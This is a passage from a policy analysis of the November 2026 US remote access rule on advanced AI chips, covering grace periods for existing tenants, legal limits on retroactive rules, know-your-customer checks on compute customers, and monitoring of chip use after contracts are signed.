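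The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had another chance to explain its reading in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance dated the headquarters test to 17 November 2023 but did not mention remote users. BIS could reply that exporters had asked about customers' locations, not about rentals. It had also told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. But that warning was not a ban, and six months before the new rule BIS still had not told data centres that having a Chinese main tenant could be a violation.

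An operator with a Chinese main tenant should not rely on BIS's May concession, which let genuine data centre operators keep running their chips for the time being. The concession covers only operators that otherwise comply with the regulations, and BIS now says that this kind of tenancy did not comply. It also does not excuse earlier violations or replace the licence that existing providers need by 17 February.

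The decision whether to disclose is difficult for such an operator, because a disclosure usually reduces any penalty but also gives BIS a detailed account of conduct that many lawyers thought was legal. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. The operator could describe the facts without accepting BIS's interpretation. If it also wants a licence to keep its tenant, it will probably have to state in the application how much compute the tenant uses, so BIS will learn about the arrangement even without a disclosure. It therefore makes sense to prepare the disclosure and the application together.

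### Listing the company that received the right

If BIS can identify the company that received the chips or the contract, it can put that company on the Entity List without proving that an earlier transfer broke the law. The Commerce Department justified listing Megaspeed and six other companies by citing "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), a commentary on Bloomberg's reporting. Because a listing is based on future risk, it matters little whether the company got its chips before or after a particular date.

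The listing of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, quickly led DayOne to end contracts that were already running. Freedom Bunker probably reads too much into DayOne's 90-day notice when it suggests that DayOne chose it to match the grace period in the remote access rule, because 90 days from DayOne's first calls to its lenders would end on 22 February, after the rule's deadline.

Pressure from lenders and investors is a better explanation. A listing restricts the supply of controlled items and doesn't by itself require a landlord to evict a tenant. But DayOne still hopes to sell shares in the United States. Citi and JPMorgan had already added wording on export controls and the Entity List to a proposed $6.6 billion loan for Bridge, Megaspeed's other landlord, and that wording could let them declare a default.

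Officials can list only the companies they know about, and a listed company can pass its contracts on to another one. Sanctions officials have the same problem when a businessman who expects a listing gives his shares to a relative the day before. They can also list the relative, or show that the businessman still has an interest in the shares. EU and British officials can also use their control tests, but BIS has no such test for the Entity List, so it would have to list the new holder by name.

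### Undoing recent transfers

Insolvency law goes further and can undo some transfers made before a bankruptcy. Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee can recover some payments that a company made to its creditors in the 90 days before it filed, or in the year before if the creditor was an insider such as a director. If the company transferred property to cheat its creditors, the trustee can go back two years. A recipient who paid a fair price in good faith has some protection.

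Export controls could have a similar rule. Congress might, for instance, treat any transfer of compute to a D:5 company in the six months before a restriction as if it had happened after the restriction. Officials would then not have to prove that the company knew the restriction was coming, which is usually the hardest part to prove.

The comparison with insolvency is limited, however. A trustee tries to recover money so that all the creditors can share it. Voiding a compute contract would return the reservation to a company that may no longer want it or exist, and nobody could return the computing time already used. The contract might also be governed by Singapore or English law, and courts there would not necessarily accept an American declaration that it was void. BIS can already restrict future use, so it would gain little from undoing the transfer.

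A look-back date would be more useful for deciding who gets a grace period. If BIS had given the 90 days only to customers whose access began before 1 October 2026, the companies that Reuters found seeking capacity in November would have gained nothing by hurrying, while INF Tech's older rental in Indonesia would still have qualified. Some customers who signed in October for ordinary reasons would have lost three months of service, a much smaller loss than having a contract cancelled from the start.

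### Restricting without notice

BIS can also prevent last-minute transfers by making a rule effective as soon as it is public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments first. The Affiliates Rule, for example, took effect on 29 September 2025, the day BIS made it available for public inspection. It was officially published the next day, according to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025). BIS accepted comments for the following month and issued a temporary licence for some transactions.

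That speed burdened suppliers, who suddenly had to establish who owned every foreign company in a transaction. Some would have needed weeks to do this. Surprise is also less effective when Congress has been debating the same restriction in public, because companies can prepare without knowing the exact date.

BIS left three days between releasing the remote access rule and putting it into effect. The deadline provision covers data centres that were serving D:5 companies "prior to the publication date". An operator could therefore have read the rule on 16 November, brought a Chinese customer online on 17 November and claimed to be an existing provider. Few companies could arrange a large rental from scratch in that time, but one that had been negotiating for weeks could have signed early. BIS could have prevented this by making the release date the cut-off.

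### One reservation, four dates

This example tests how the remote access rule affects an earlier assignment. B, a Singapore company, has reserved 1,000 of the 4,000 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre. It assigns the reservation to A, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. A's chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the threshold, but make up only a quarter of the data centre's computing power. A starts using the chips on the day of the assignment. The operator knows who A is and has no other D:5 customers.

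| Date of the assignment | Use before 19 November 2026 | Use from 19 November to 17 February | Use after 17 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lawful | Operator may continue | Operator needs a licence or risks export restrictions |
| 17 November 2026 | Lawful | Operator can probably continue | Operator needs a licence or risks export restrictions |
| January 2027 | None | Operator needs a licence before A starts | Operator needs a licence |
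| March 2027 | None | None | Operator needs a licence before A starts |

If A had taken 2,200 chips in the 2024 assignment, it would have used 55% of the data centre's capacity, and BIS could argue that the older control had required a licence from the beginning. If the chips were in Malaysia before A arrived, BIS would also have to show that giving them to a new remote customer was a transfer (in-country). In 2024, companies had little reason to think it was. An assignment in October 2023 would have come before even the older control took effect.

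Whether the 17 November assignment is covered depends on when the operator started providing access. If A signed that day but received its log-ins on 20 November, the data centre wasn't serving it before publication, and the operator needed a licence before giving it access. The contract might still be valid, and A would then have a right to chips that the operator could not lawfully let it use without a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, so operators with customers who arrived that week have particular reason to be careful.

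The January assignment falls within the 90-day grace period, but this doesn't help A, because the grace period allows existing providers to continue their services, not to take on new D:5 customers. The case is harder if B is also a Chinese company and has been using the chips since 2024. The data centre would then provide the same amount of compute to D:5 companies after the assignment as before, so the operator could argue that it was continuing the same service. BIS could reply that A is a new end user, and the transition provision doesn't clearly resolve the question. Until BIS does, the operator should get a licence before admitting A.

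The grace period will be over by March. If B is Chinese and the operator obtained a licence to keep serving it, that licence may not cover A. BIS will have reviewed B's ownership and plans, and A may have a different business and different links to the Chinese government.

An assignment in the other direction is much simpler. If A transfers its reservation to a Japanese company in January, and that company isn't working for a D:5 company, section 744.24 does not require a licence. A grace period helps by giving A time to find a buyer and the operator time to check the buyer. If A waits until March without a licence, selling then will not cancel any consequences of the weeks after 17 February.

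### Legal limits on reaching back

The US Supreme Court distinguishes between changing the legal effect of a completed act and regulating later conduct. In 1984, the health department issued a rule that reduced what it owed hospitals for treatment in earlier years, then tried to recover the difference. The Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

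*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) concerned a statute that let victims of workplace discrimination claim new kinds of damages. The US Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to conduct from before it was passed. The Court asked whether a new law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", and presumed that Congress did not intend this unless it had clearly said so.

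These cases do little to undermine restrictions on future use. A Chinese company's rental in February 2027 is not a completed event just because the contract dates from 2024. New rules in regulated industries often make old contracts less valuable. An operator would have a stronger argument that BIS has no authority over the service than that the restriction is retroactive.

BIS's reading of the 2023 control is more open to challenge. BIS says the reading clarifies an existing rule and is not a retroactive change, but a court would have to decide whether that is true. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services, and its three years of silence about remote tenants, weigh against its claim.

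Companies are also entitled to fair notice before the government penalises them. *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) involved a situation somewhat like that of data centre operators. Drug companies had treated their sales representatives as exempt from overtime pay for decades, and the Labor Department had never brought a case against them for it. The department then announced that the practice was unlawful. The Supreme Court refused to defer to this interpretation, partly because it would have exposed the companies to huge liabilities for conduct they had no reason to think was illegal.

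Data centres have a weaker case in one respect, because their industry's practice was only years old, not decades. But Datasection announced its contracts publicly, and Nscale's dependence on ByteDance's subsidiary appeared in a filing with American regulators. Companies that thought they were breaking the law would probably not have published the evidence.

Criminal cases would be harder still, because the US Constitution forbids laws that make an act a crime after the event, and a conviction under the export control statute requires proof that the person acted wilfully. An operator that followed published BIS opinions and its lawyers' advice would have a strong defence, but one that used a front company to hide its Chinese tenant would not, because concealment suggests that it believed the tenancy was unlawful. Nobody who starts such an arrangement after 16 November 2026 can plausibly claim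 not to know BIS's interpretation.

People who later acquire a contract without knowing its history also deserve protection. A Japanese manufacturer that takes over A's reservation in 2028 will use the chips for its own work, so stopping it would serve no purpose. It would be worse off if it bought the chips and then learned that someone had exported them illegally, because it could not freely use or resell them. A buyer of compute should therefore ask who used the reservation before, and a buyer of chips should also ask how they reached the data centre.

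### Which earlier transfers officials can police

Officials have the best chance of policing earlier transfers when the real user still depends on a provider they can identify. The provider has to supply power, machines and network access every day, so BIS can put pressure on it whenever the transfer took place. The three large data centres in Johor that account for most of the known rentals are examples. If their operators report their customers honestly, BIS will not need to know why each customer signed when it did.

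An earlier transfer that put the right in an intermediary's name is much harder to police. The law allows BIS to restrict the real user, but an operator that doesn't know about that user won't apply for a licence by 17 February. The deadline may help identify honest operators' Chinese customers without exposing hidden ones. Investigators will have to look for those in payments, ownership records and log-ins. The months before the rule are a sensible place to start, because companies had the strongest reason to make transfers then.

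Penalties for past use are realistic only in some cases. If a Chinese company used less than half of a data centre's capacity and had not bought the chips, its rental was lawful even under BIS's interpretation, unless some other restriction applied. If it used more than half, BIS can seek disclosures and settlements but would struggle to punish an operator that acted openly. Smuggling chips into China and making false statements about a customer are better targets because both were already illegal.

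A rule cannot undo computing that a company has already done. From July 2024 to 19 November 2026, A's 1,000 H100 chips could have performed about 3 × 10^25 operations at 40% of full speed. If A used them to train a model and then moved the model to Beijing, the group can keep running it there after A loses the reservation. Companies can also keep the answers they collected from hosted models before a developer closed their accounts. Officials can limit these gains only by acting sooner, and BIS issued the rule ten months after the House passed its bill.

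## Checking customers and their customers

The remote access rule depends heavily on operators' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Copying banks' checks is not enough for compute providers, because a D:5 company can benefit from a contract without owning any part of the company that signed it.

### Five steps for a compute provider

Suppose B, a Singapore company, asks a Malaysian data centre for 1,000 B200 chips for three years. At $3 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $26 million a year. The data centre first has to establish that B exists and who runs it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests collecting a customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and senior managers, then checking them against government registers. These checks are necessary, but a front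 company can easily pass them because it usually has all of these documents.

The second step is to find the owners. US banks must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, directly or indirectly, and one person who manages it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). This test is a poor fit for export controls, which depend on where companies have their headquarters. If B belongs to a large listed group in Shenzhen with no 25% shareholder, a bank could complete its form with the name of B's managing director in Singapore. The data centre should trace B's parent companies up to the ultimate parent and record where each has its headquarters. It still needs the individual owners' names for sanctions checks.

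Next, the data centre asks what B wants the chips for and who else will use them. B might answer that it is building a customer service chatbot for Asian banks. If B's accounts show annual revenue of $2 million, the data centre should ask who is paying the other $24 million and whose model the chips will train. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary is providing access or training models for a restricted company. A useful answer from B would name its largest clients.

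The data centre then sets a risk level. Egan and Heim's warning signs include unclear funding, requests for much more compute than leading models normally need, links between the customer's board and a country of concern, and senior managers' affiliations with research institutions in such a country. The managers' affiliations are weak evidence on their own, and relying on them would put many honest researchers under suspicion. A customer rated low-risk might need only a yearly review, while B should have to provide bank statements and client contracts before it gets any chips. Under BIS guidance, an exporter that still has doubts after making enquiries should refrain from the transaction or send BIS the relevant information, for example in a licence application.

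The last step is to repeat the check when something changes. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed a similar approach for banks in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), a bank would identify a customer's owners when the customer opens a first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and as often as the customer's risk requires. It would no longer have to do so for every new account, a change FinCEN had already allowed in February. Compute providers should also repeat the check when a customer orders more chips, because a small addition can take a D:5 company above the licence threshold.

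### Which step catches a transferred contract

If B passes its contract right to A, the step that can reveal A depends on the type of transfer.

| How A gets the compute | Step that can reveal A | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Novation | Identity | A signs as a new customer, so the provider starts again |
| Assignment without notice | Repeat check | A new payer or a request for new accounts prompts the provider to look |
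| Resale or shared log-ins | Purpose | The provider asks B who else uses the chips, and asks again later |
| Purchase of B | Owners, in a repeat check | The provider learns of the sale or reaches a scheduled review |

Except after a novation, the repeat check matters more than the first, because B may have answered every question honestly when it signed and then sold the capacity a year later. A second check also lets the provider compare B's stated clients, payments and staff with its earlier answers, which may make it harder for a dishonest B to stay consistent.

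If a provider reviews customers once a year and transfers can happen on any day, it discovers a transfer six months late on average. In six months, A could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations on 1,000 B200 chips running at 40% of full speed. Reviewing high-risk customers every three months would cut the average delay to about six weeks. Changes in payment details and log-ins can prompt an earlier review, and records of both are also useful for monitoring after the contract is signed.

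### GovAI's 2023 proposals

In October 2023, Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but only on customers approaching the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. They estimated that this would cover only a handful of models at the time. Providers could calculate each customer's total computation from the chip-hours on its bills, without looking at its code or data.

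The provider would identify the customer and its owners, ask about its purpose and, where relevant, investigate anyone subletting the compute. It would report high-risk customers to the government and refuse customers the law barred. The proposal covered intermediaries only if they rented more compute than the threshold.

In December 2023 the pair sent the Commerce Department more detailed advice. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) supported an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. (Infrastructure-as-a-service means renting basic computing resources, including AI chips, over a network.) Below the threshold, cloud companies would report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. A sudden rise in small rentals by Chinese customers might suggest that developers were splitting up large training runs.

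Their threshold counts computation over time, while the remote access rule counts the computing power available at once. A cumulative total is a better measure of whether a customer could train a leading model. Four GB200 racks stay below the rule's limit, for example, but would perform just over 10^26 operations in five years at full speed. The rule's measure is easier to apply in advance, because the provider only needs to know how many chips the customer will get.

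Heim and Egan also opposed a ban on all Chinese customers. They preferred to restrict listed companies and keep the option of cutting off others, since a provider can withdraw access to a chip at any time, while an exported chip is hard to recall. The remote access rule is broader in this respect, because it covers every D:5 company above the threshold, listed or not.

### The January 2024 proposal for American cloud providers

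BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the Commerce Department's plan for American cloud providers. The plan combined President Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and verify the identities of its foreign customers, whatever the size of their accounts. In practice, it would also have needed to ask American customers for some information to establish that they were not foreign.

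Foreign resellers, meaning foreign companies that use an account with an American provider to supply others, would have had to verify their own foreign customers and report any that were training large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The provider would have passed these reports to the department with its own, and would have had to stop any reseller that did not report from reselling its service.

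These duties extended to the reseller's customers but no further. Under the proposal's definition, a company that rented capacity from the reseller and rented it out again would not count as a foreign reseller, because it had no account with the American provider. The reseller would have had to identify that company, but the company would not have had to identify its own customers. Anyone who wanted to hide could therefore have rented through another intermediary.

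The proposal would have helped identify the customers behind the small Chinese purchases that Reuters found in 2024. Yunda Technology, which supplied Shenzhen University's Amazon account, would have had to record the university's identity, but that alone would not have ended the rental. The Commerce Department could have restricted accounts after investigating and finding a pattern of malicious hacking linked to a foreign person or country, but training a model on rented chips is not hacking.

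The scheme would have done little about the largest known rentals. Aolani, Datasection and Nscale are not American companies, so their customers would have been outside it unless the company they rented from was reselling an American provider's service. Some companies commenting on an earlier draft argued that the duties should not even cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

The Commerce Department was expected to issue final rules by the end of 2024, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but the proposal's other basis, the 2021 order on hackers, remained. In spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American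 Security.

### The January 2026 conditions on chip sales to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) let exporters apply to sell some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to customers in China and Macau, with conditions that include customer checks. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and a list of the remote users the buyer intends to serve. The exporter is responsible for this information, although most of it has to come from the buyer.

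The list covers users located in eight countries or territories, including China, Russia and Iran, and users elsewhere that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those places. It includes users of any size, so a Chinese cloud company that planned to rent its H200 chips to 3,000 local start-ups would have to name all of them.

The conditions also cover models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass the weights of these models to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its cloud customers must also not give barred military users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. These conditions address a risk that an ordinary customer check misses, since a lawful user could train a model and hand it to a company that would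 have failed the check.

An exporter that neither provides the certification nor commits to providing it before export faces a presumption of denial. BIS says it will routinely confirm the information. But the list names intended users at the time of the application, and the certification sets no timetable for updating it. If a start-up on the list sells its capacity to another company six months later, BIS might not hear about it unless the licence requires an update.

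BIS estimated that the rule would add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to identify hundreds of remote users.

### The remote access rule

The remote access rule uses chip suppliers to make data centres check their customers. A supplier that wants to show it had no knowledge of a restricted use must obtain information about the data centre's checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The supplier must keep records of these checks and be able to give them to BIS. When it ships without a licence, it must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review.

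If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use. It then needs a licence unless it resolves the doubt before shipping, for instance by getting the missing ownership records. Before November, a supplier that asked fewer questions had less reason to know about a Chinese tenant.

The rule sets a threshold for requiring a licence but no threshold for checking customers. For example, 20 small, unrelated Chinese customers with 17 B200 chips each would have 340 chips and 12.2 million TPP in total. If BIS adds separate customers together, a data centre serving them would exceed the licence threshold. The data centre therefore needs to know where its small customers are headquartered too, although it can keep its detailed enquiries for large ones.

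Data centres also have to check beyond their direct customers, because the rule covers a customer that trains or provides models for a D:5 company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data centres may have to amend their customer contracts, and that those customers may have to change their terms with their own clients. A data centre in Tokyo might need information from a Singapore software firm about a client in Shenzhen that the data centre has no contract with.

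BIS does not specify what "sufficient" information is. A data centre may be reluctant to give its supplier a full customer list, because the supplier also sells to the data centre's competitors. As a compromise, the data centre could tell the supplier how much compute D:5 companies receive and how it checks ownership, and keep its customers' names available for BIS. A supplier that knows the data centre could easily have missed a customer should ask for more information.

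Two groups of providers may never get a supplier's questionnaire. A foreign data centre that already has all the chips it needs has no new supplier to satisfy, although it still needs a licence if it knowingly starts providing D:5 companies with too much compute. A data centre in the United States is outside this control, and the 2024 proposal that would have covered it did not become law.

| Proposal or rule | Who checks | Which customers | How far down | If a check fails |
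|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | US compute providers | Those near the threshold for leading models | Owners and, where relevant, sublessors | Provider reports high-risk customers and refuses barred ones |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | All foreign customers; reports only on large training runs | The reseller's customers | Provider stops a reseller that does not report; the department can restrict some accounts |
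| Conditions on sales to China, January 2026 | Chip exporter, with information from the buyer | All intended remote users linked to listed countries | The buyer's remote users and the models they train | Presumption of denial |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip supplier, using the data centre's checks | All the data centre's customers, to find D:5 companies | Customers' clients, if the data centre's compute serves them | Supplier presumed to know; licence needed unless it resolves the doubt |

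The two rules now in force put the legal burden on the company selling the chips, whereas the two earlier proposals put it on the company renting them out. Chip sellers are fewer and easier for BIS to reach, but they are further from the users, so they depend on information that others collect.

### How well intermediaries check

Banks' early record suggests that a legal duty to check achieves little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also became more evasive as a result, so some of the benefit probably disappeared as people learned what banks were looking for.

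In 2021, the Commerce Department asked what information cloud providers collected before opening an account. Commenters said there was no standard set, but that providers normally required an email address and a payment method. Those details would not identify a customer's owners or the customer's own customers.

Issues in Science and Technology points out that only journalists noticed Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's servers. This is good evidence that nobody was checking, but weaker evidence about whether a check would have worked, because neither Amazon nor its reseller had a duty to carry one out. The known cases are also a biased sample, since a front company that fails a check and goes away rarely makes the news.

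Chip suppliers checked some customers, but not always for long. Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days, which was enough time to confirm that the company was registered and had a bank account, but very little time to find out who was behind it. Nvidia also stood to gain from a large order, as do most companies that run KYC checks.

Lenders have less to gain from any one tenant, and they became more active after the remote access rule. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, asked data centre clients in South-East Asia to identify who was using their chips and prove that they complied with the rule. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg report, adds that the banks started with companies that buy chips and rent out the computing power. Lenders also froze preparations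 for a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance.

OCBC expects few problems because most of its data centre lending goes to large American cloud companies. This is a reasonable guide to whether the loans will be repaid, but a weak guide to who uses the chips. Tencent's cancelled lease, for example, was with Oracle, an American cloud company.

Asking at every level doesn't necessarily produce independent evidence. A bank asks the data centre, which asks its customer B, which asks its own customer A. If each company has a 90% chance of giving a correct answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, the bank has about a 73% chance of getting a correct one. If A lies to B, the data centre and the bank end up with the same false statement in their files. A bank or supplier learns more from one document that A did not write, such as a company register or an audited account, than from another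 signed questionnaire.

### Twenty fronts among 10,000 customers

Even a good check produces many false alarms when most customers are honest. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, and 20 of them are fronts for D:5 companies. Its check catches 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 18 fronts and 499 customers that are not fronts.

| | Fronts | Other customers | Total |
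|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |

Only 18 of the 517 flagged customers, or 3.5%, are fronts. At four hours per customer, reviewing them all would take more than 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. A provider that closed every flagged account would drop about 28 honest customers for each front.

Checking only customers above a size threshold gives staff fewer cases to investigate. Suppose 300 customers rent enough compute to be checked, including 12 of the 20 fronts. The provider would catch about 11 fronts and wrongly flag about 14 other customers. Staff would have 25 cases instead of 517, and almost half would be fronts. But the provider would miss nine fronts, eight of them because they fell below the threshold.

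That may be a reasonable trade-off if the eight use little compute. But if the threshold is public and half of the 12 large fronts respond by splitting their orders between several names or providers, the same check would find only about five of the original 20. Some bank customers did much the same after the law required reports of transactions above $10,000 in a day. They broke their transactions into smaller ones, which Congress later made a crime.

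Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. Two providers can use a technique called private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This catches a company that uses its own name at both, but to catch one that uses two subsidiaries, the providers would have to compare ultimate parents, which depends on the ownership check.

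The mix of customers matters as much as the quality of the check. At a neocloud with 50 customers, 10 of them fronts, the same check would flag nine fronts and two honest customers. BIS would therefore get more from thorough checks at the relatively few foreign data centres with large clusters and many intermediary customers than from the same check at every cloud company. The new rule partly does this, because it applies only to data centres with advanced chips.

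### Objections to wider checks

Some companies and privacy advocates worry that customer checks amount to surveillance of private computing. The fellow writing in Issues in Science and Technology replies that the checks would cover customers' identities, not the contents of their work, and that people accept the same checks at banks. This answers the objection for most corporate customers, but less well for individuals. Egan and Heim's list includes owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers, which a thief could use if a provider stored them badly. Providers could reduce this risk by deleting their copies of documents and keeping only proof that they checked them, although investigators would then have less evidence.

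Cost is a more serious problem for small providers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022. They expected compute checks to cost much less, because only the largest cloud companies would have customers near their high threshold. The remote access rule's threshold is far lower, so many neoclouds now have to check customers.

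The cost is still small relative to a large contract. The smallest B200 rental that exceeds the licence threshold, 334 chips at $3 an hour, brings in about $8.8 million a year, so even a $20,000 investigation would cost about 0.2% of that. Checks are harder to justify for a neocloud with 1,000 customers who each rent a few chips, because even a $500 check on each would cost $500,000 in total. Such a neocloud could ask every customer where its ultimate parent is headquartered and run the remaining checks only on customers with warning signs or larger orders. Another option is to exempt providers that follow approved security practices, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but some commenters thought exemptions would defeat the proposal's purpose.

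American cloud companies also feared losing customers to foreign competitors with looser checks. This was a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, which covered American providers but not the foreign competitors their customers might move to. It is weaker against the remote access rule, because the same control on Nvidia chips applies if a customer moves from an American provider's data centre in Japan to a Japanese provider's. The customer can still avoid the check by using Chinese chips or finding an operator that ignores the rule. Heim and Egan proposed persuading other governments to adopt similar checks, since American pressure on chip suppliers affects only providers that still need American chips.

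The hardest objection is that some ownership information cannot be verified. Some company registers don't name the real owners, and customers can make false declarations. FinCEN's November proposal would let banks get ownership data from third parties if the customer certifies it. Certified data could still be false, but investigators would have a signed statement that they could later disprove.

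Rules can also specify what happens when information about a customer is unavailable. Under the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, a supplier that could not find out how much of its customer a listed company owned could apply for a licence. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) notes that the application had to describe the supplier's enquiries and explain why they had failed. The remote access rule's presumption of knowledge has a similar effect when a data centre cannot provide enough information.

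A data centre that asked who owned Megaspeed would have found the little-known Swiftdata, and might never have proved that anyone in China controlled Megaspeed. The new rule would make that proof unnecessary, because a chip supplier could no longer assume that a customer with unknown owners was acceptable. The presumption will also stop some honest companies whose owners value their privacy, and they will have to disclose those owners or rent less compute.

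## Watching use after the contract is signed

A provider that knows the signs of a change of user can investigate when they appear, before its next scheduled check. The evidence is spread across several parties. Cloud operators have log-in records, building owners have electricity readings, server makers have warranty claims, and governments mostly have what the companies report.

### Signs of a new user

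| Sign | Who can see it | What may suggest a new user | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Cloud operator, its bank and lenders | Another company starts paying the bills | The customer's group has centralised its payments |
| Log-ins | Cloud operator | Accounts from an unfamiliar company replace the old ones | The customer has hired a contractor |
| Support requests | Cloud operator, server maker | Another company's engineers ask for help | The customer has hired consultants |
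| Network traffic | Cloud operator, network carrier | Large transfers go to a country where the customer has no business | The customer keeps backups there |
| Workload | Cloud operator | Chips that ran a chatbot by day start running flat out all night | The customer is training its own model |
| Electricity | Building owner, power company | The tenant draws more than its declared servers need | The tenant has added servers for an existing client |
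| Chip location | Chip maker, if the chip supports checks | A chip stops answering | The machine has failed |

Log-in records usually give the most direct evidence of who is using the chips. Suppose B, the Singapore company with 1,000 reserved chips, told the operator that 12 engineers would use them. In the eighth month those engineers stop logging in, and 40 accounts with another company's email addresses appear. B may have hired a contractor, which the operator can check by asking for the contractor's name, its ultimate parent, and its agreement with B.

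Support requests are easier to overlook, but an engineer who wants quick help with a crashed training job may mention an employer or project that the account holder never declared. Server makers can also get leads from repairs. Reporters used a warranty database to trace the rack in Shanghai to Gigabyte. A warranty claim from a country the maker never shipped to is a similar lead, although the owner may have bought the machine second-hand.

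The operator can see from network records where data goes and how much is sent, but encryption normally hides the contents. Copying out a finished one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so it could look like an ordinary backup. Regular traffic over several months is better evidence of where the real user works than any single transfer.

A single event often causes several of these signs at once. If a larger group buys B, for example, the bills, email addresses and staff may all change in the same week. The operator should then repeat its ownership check, even though nobody has hidden anything.

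Company registers also show changes that a customer has not reported. Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 its sole shareholder was a Cayman Islands company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). An operator relying only on the 2024 list would by then have had the wrong owner on file. Ordinary reorganisations produce such changes too.

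### Comparing bills with allocation logs

The idea that cloud companies should keep these records for regulators predates the remote access rule. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, described providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The proposal was mainly about large training runs.

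*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an audit could work. Twice a year, the provider would add up each customer's jobs from its allocation logs, which show which chips it assigned to which customer, and compare the total with the hours it billed. It would estimate the computation by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time.

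This comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations for B's 1,000 B200 chips running for 30 days at 40% of peak speed. The bill should show 720,000 chip-hours, or $2.16 million at $3 an hour. If 1,300 chips appear in the logs, the auditor should ask who got the other 300. They might have been a free trial or replacements for failed machines.

An auditor testing compliance with the remote access rule would instead look for the largest number of chips a customer could access on any day, which the same logs record. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective because a sophisticated customer could still evade it. The audit also identifies only the company named on the account, so it can show that B's account used 1,000 chips but not that B's engineers were the ones using them.

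### Telling training from other work

The provider may also want to check whether a customer's use matches its stated purpose. Training runs a model forwards to get an answer, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference, which is running a finished model, needs only the forward step. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Three studies from 2026 tried to detect that difference without looking at customers' code or data.

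Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine chip models and built a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

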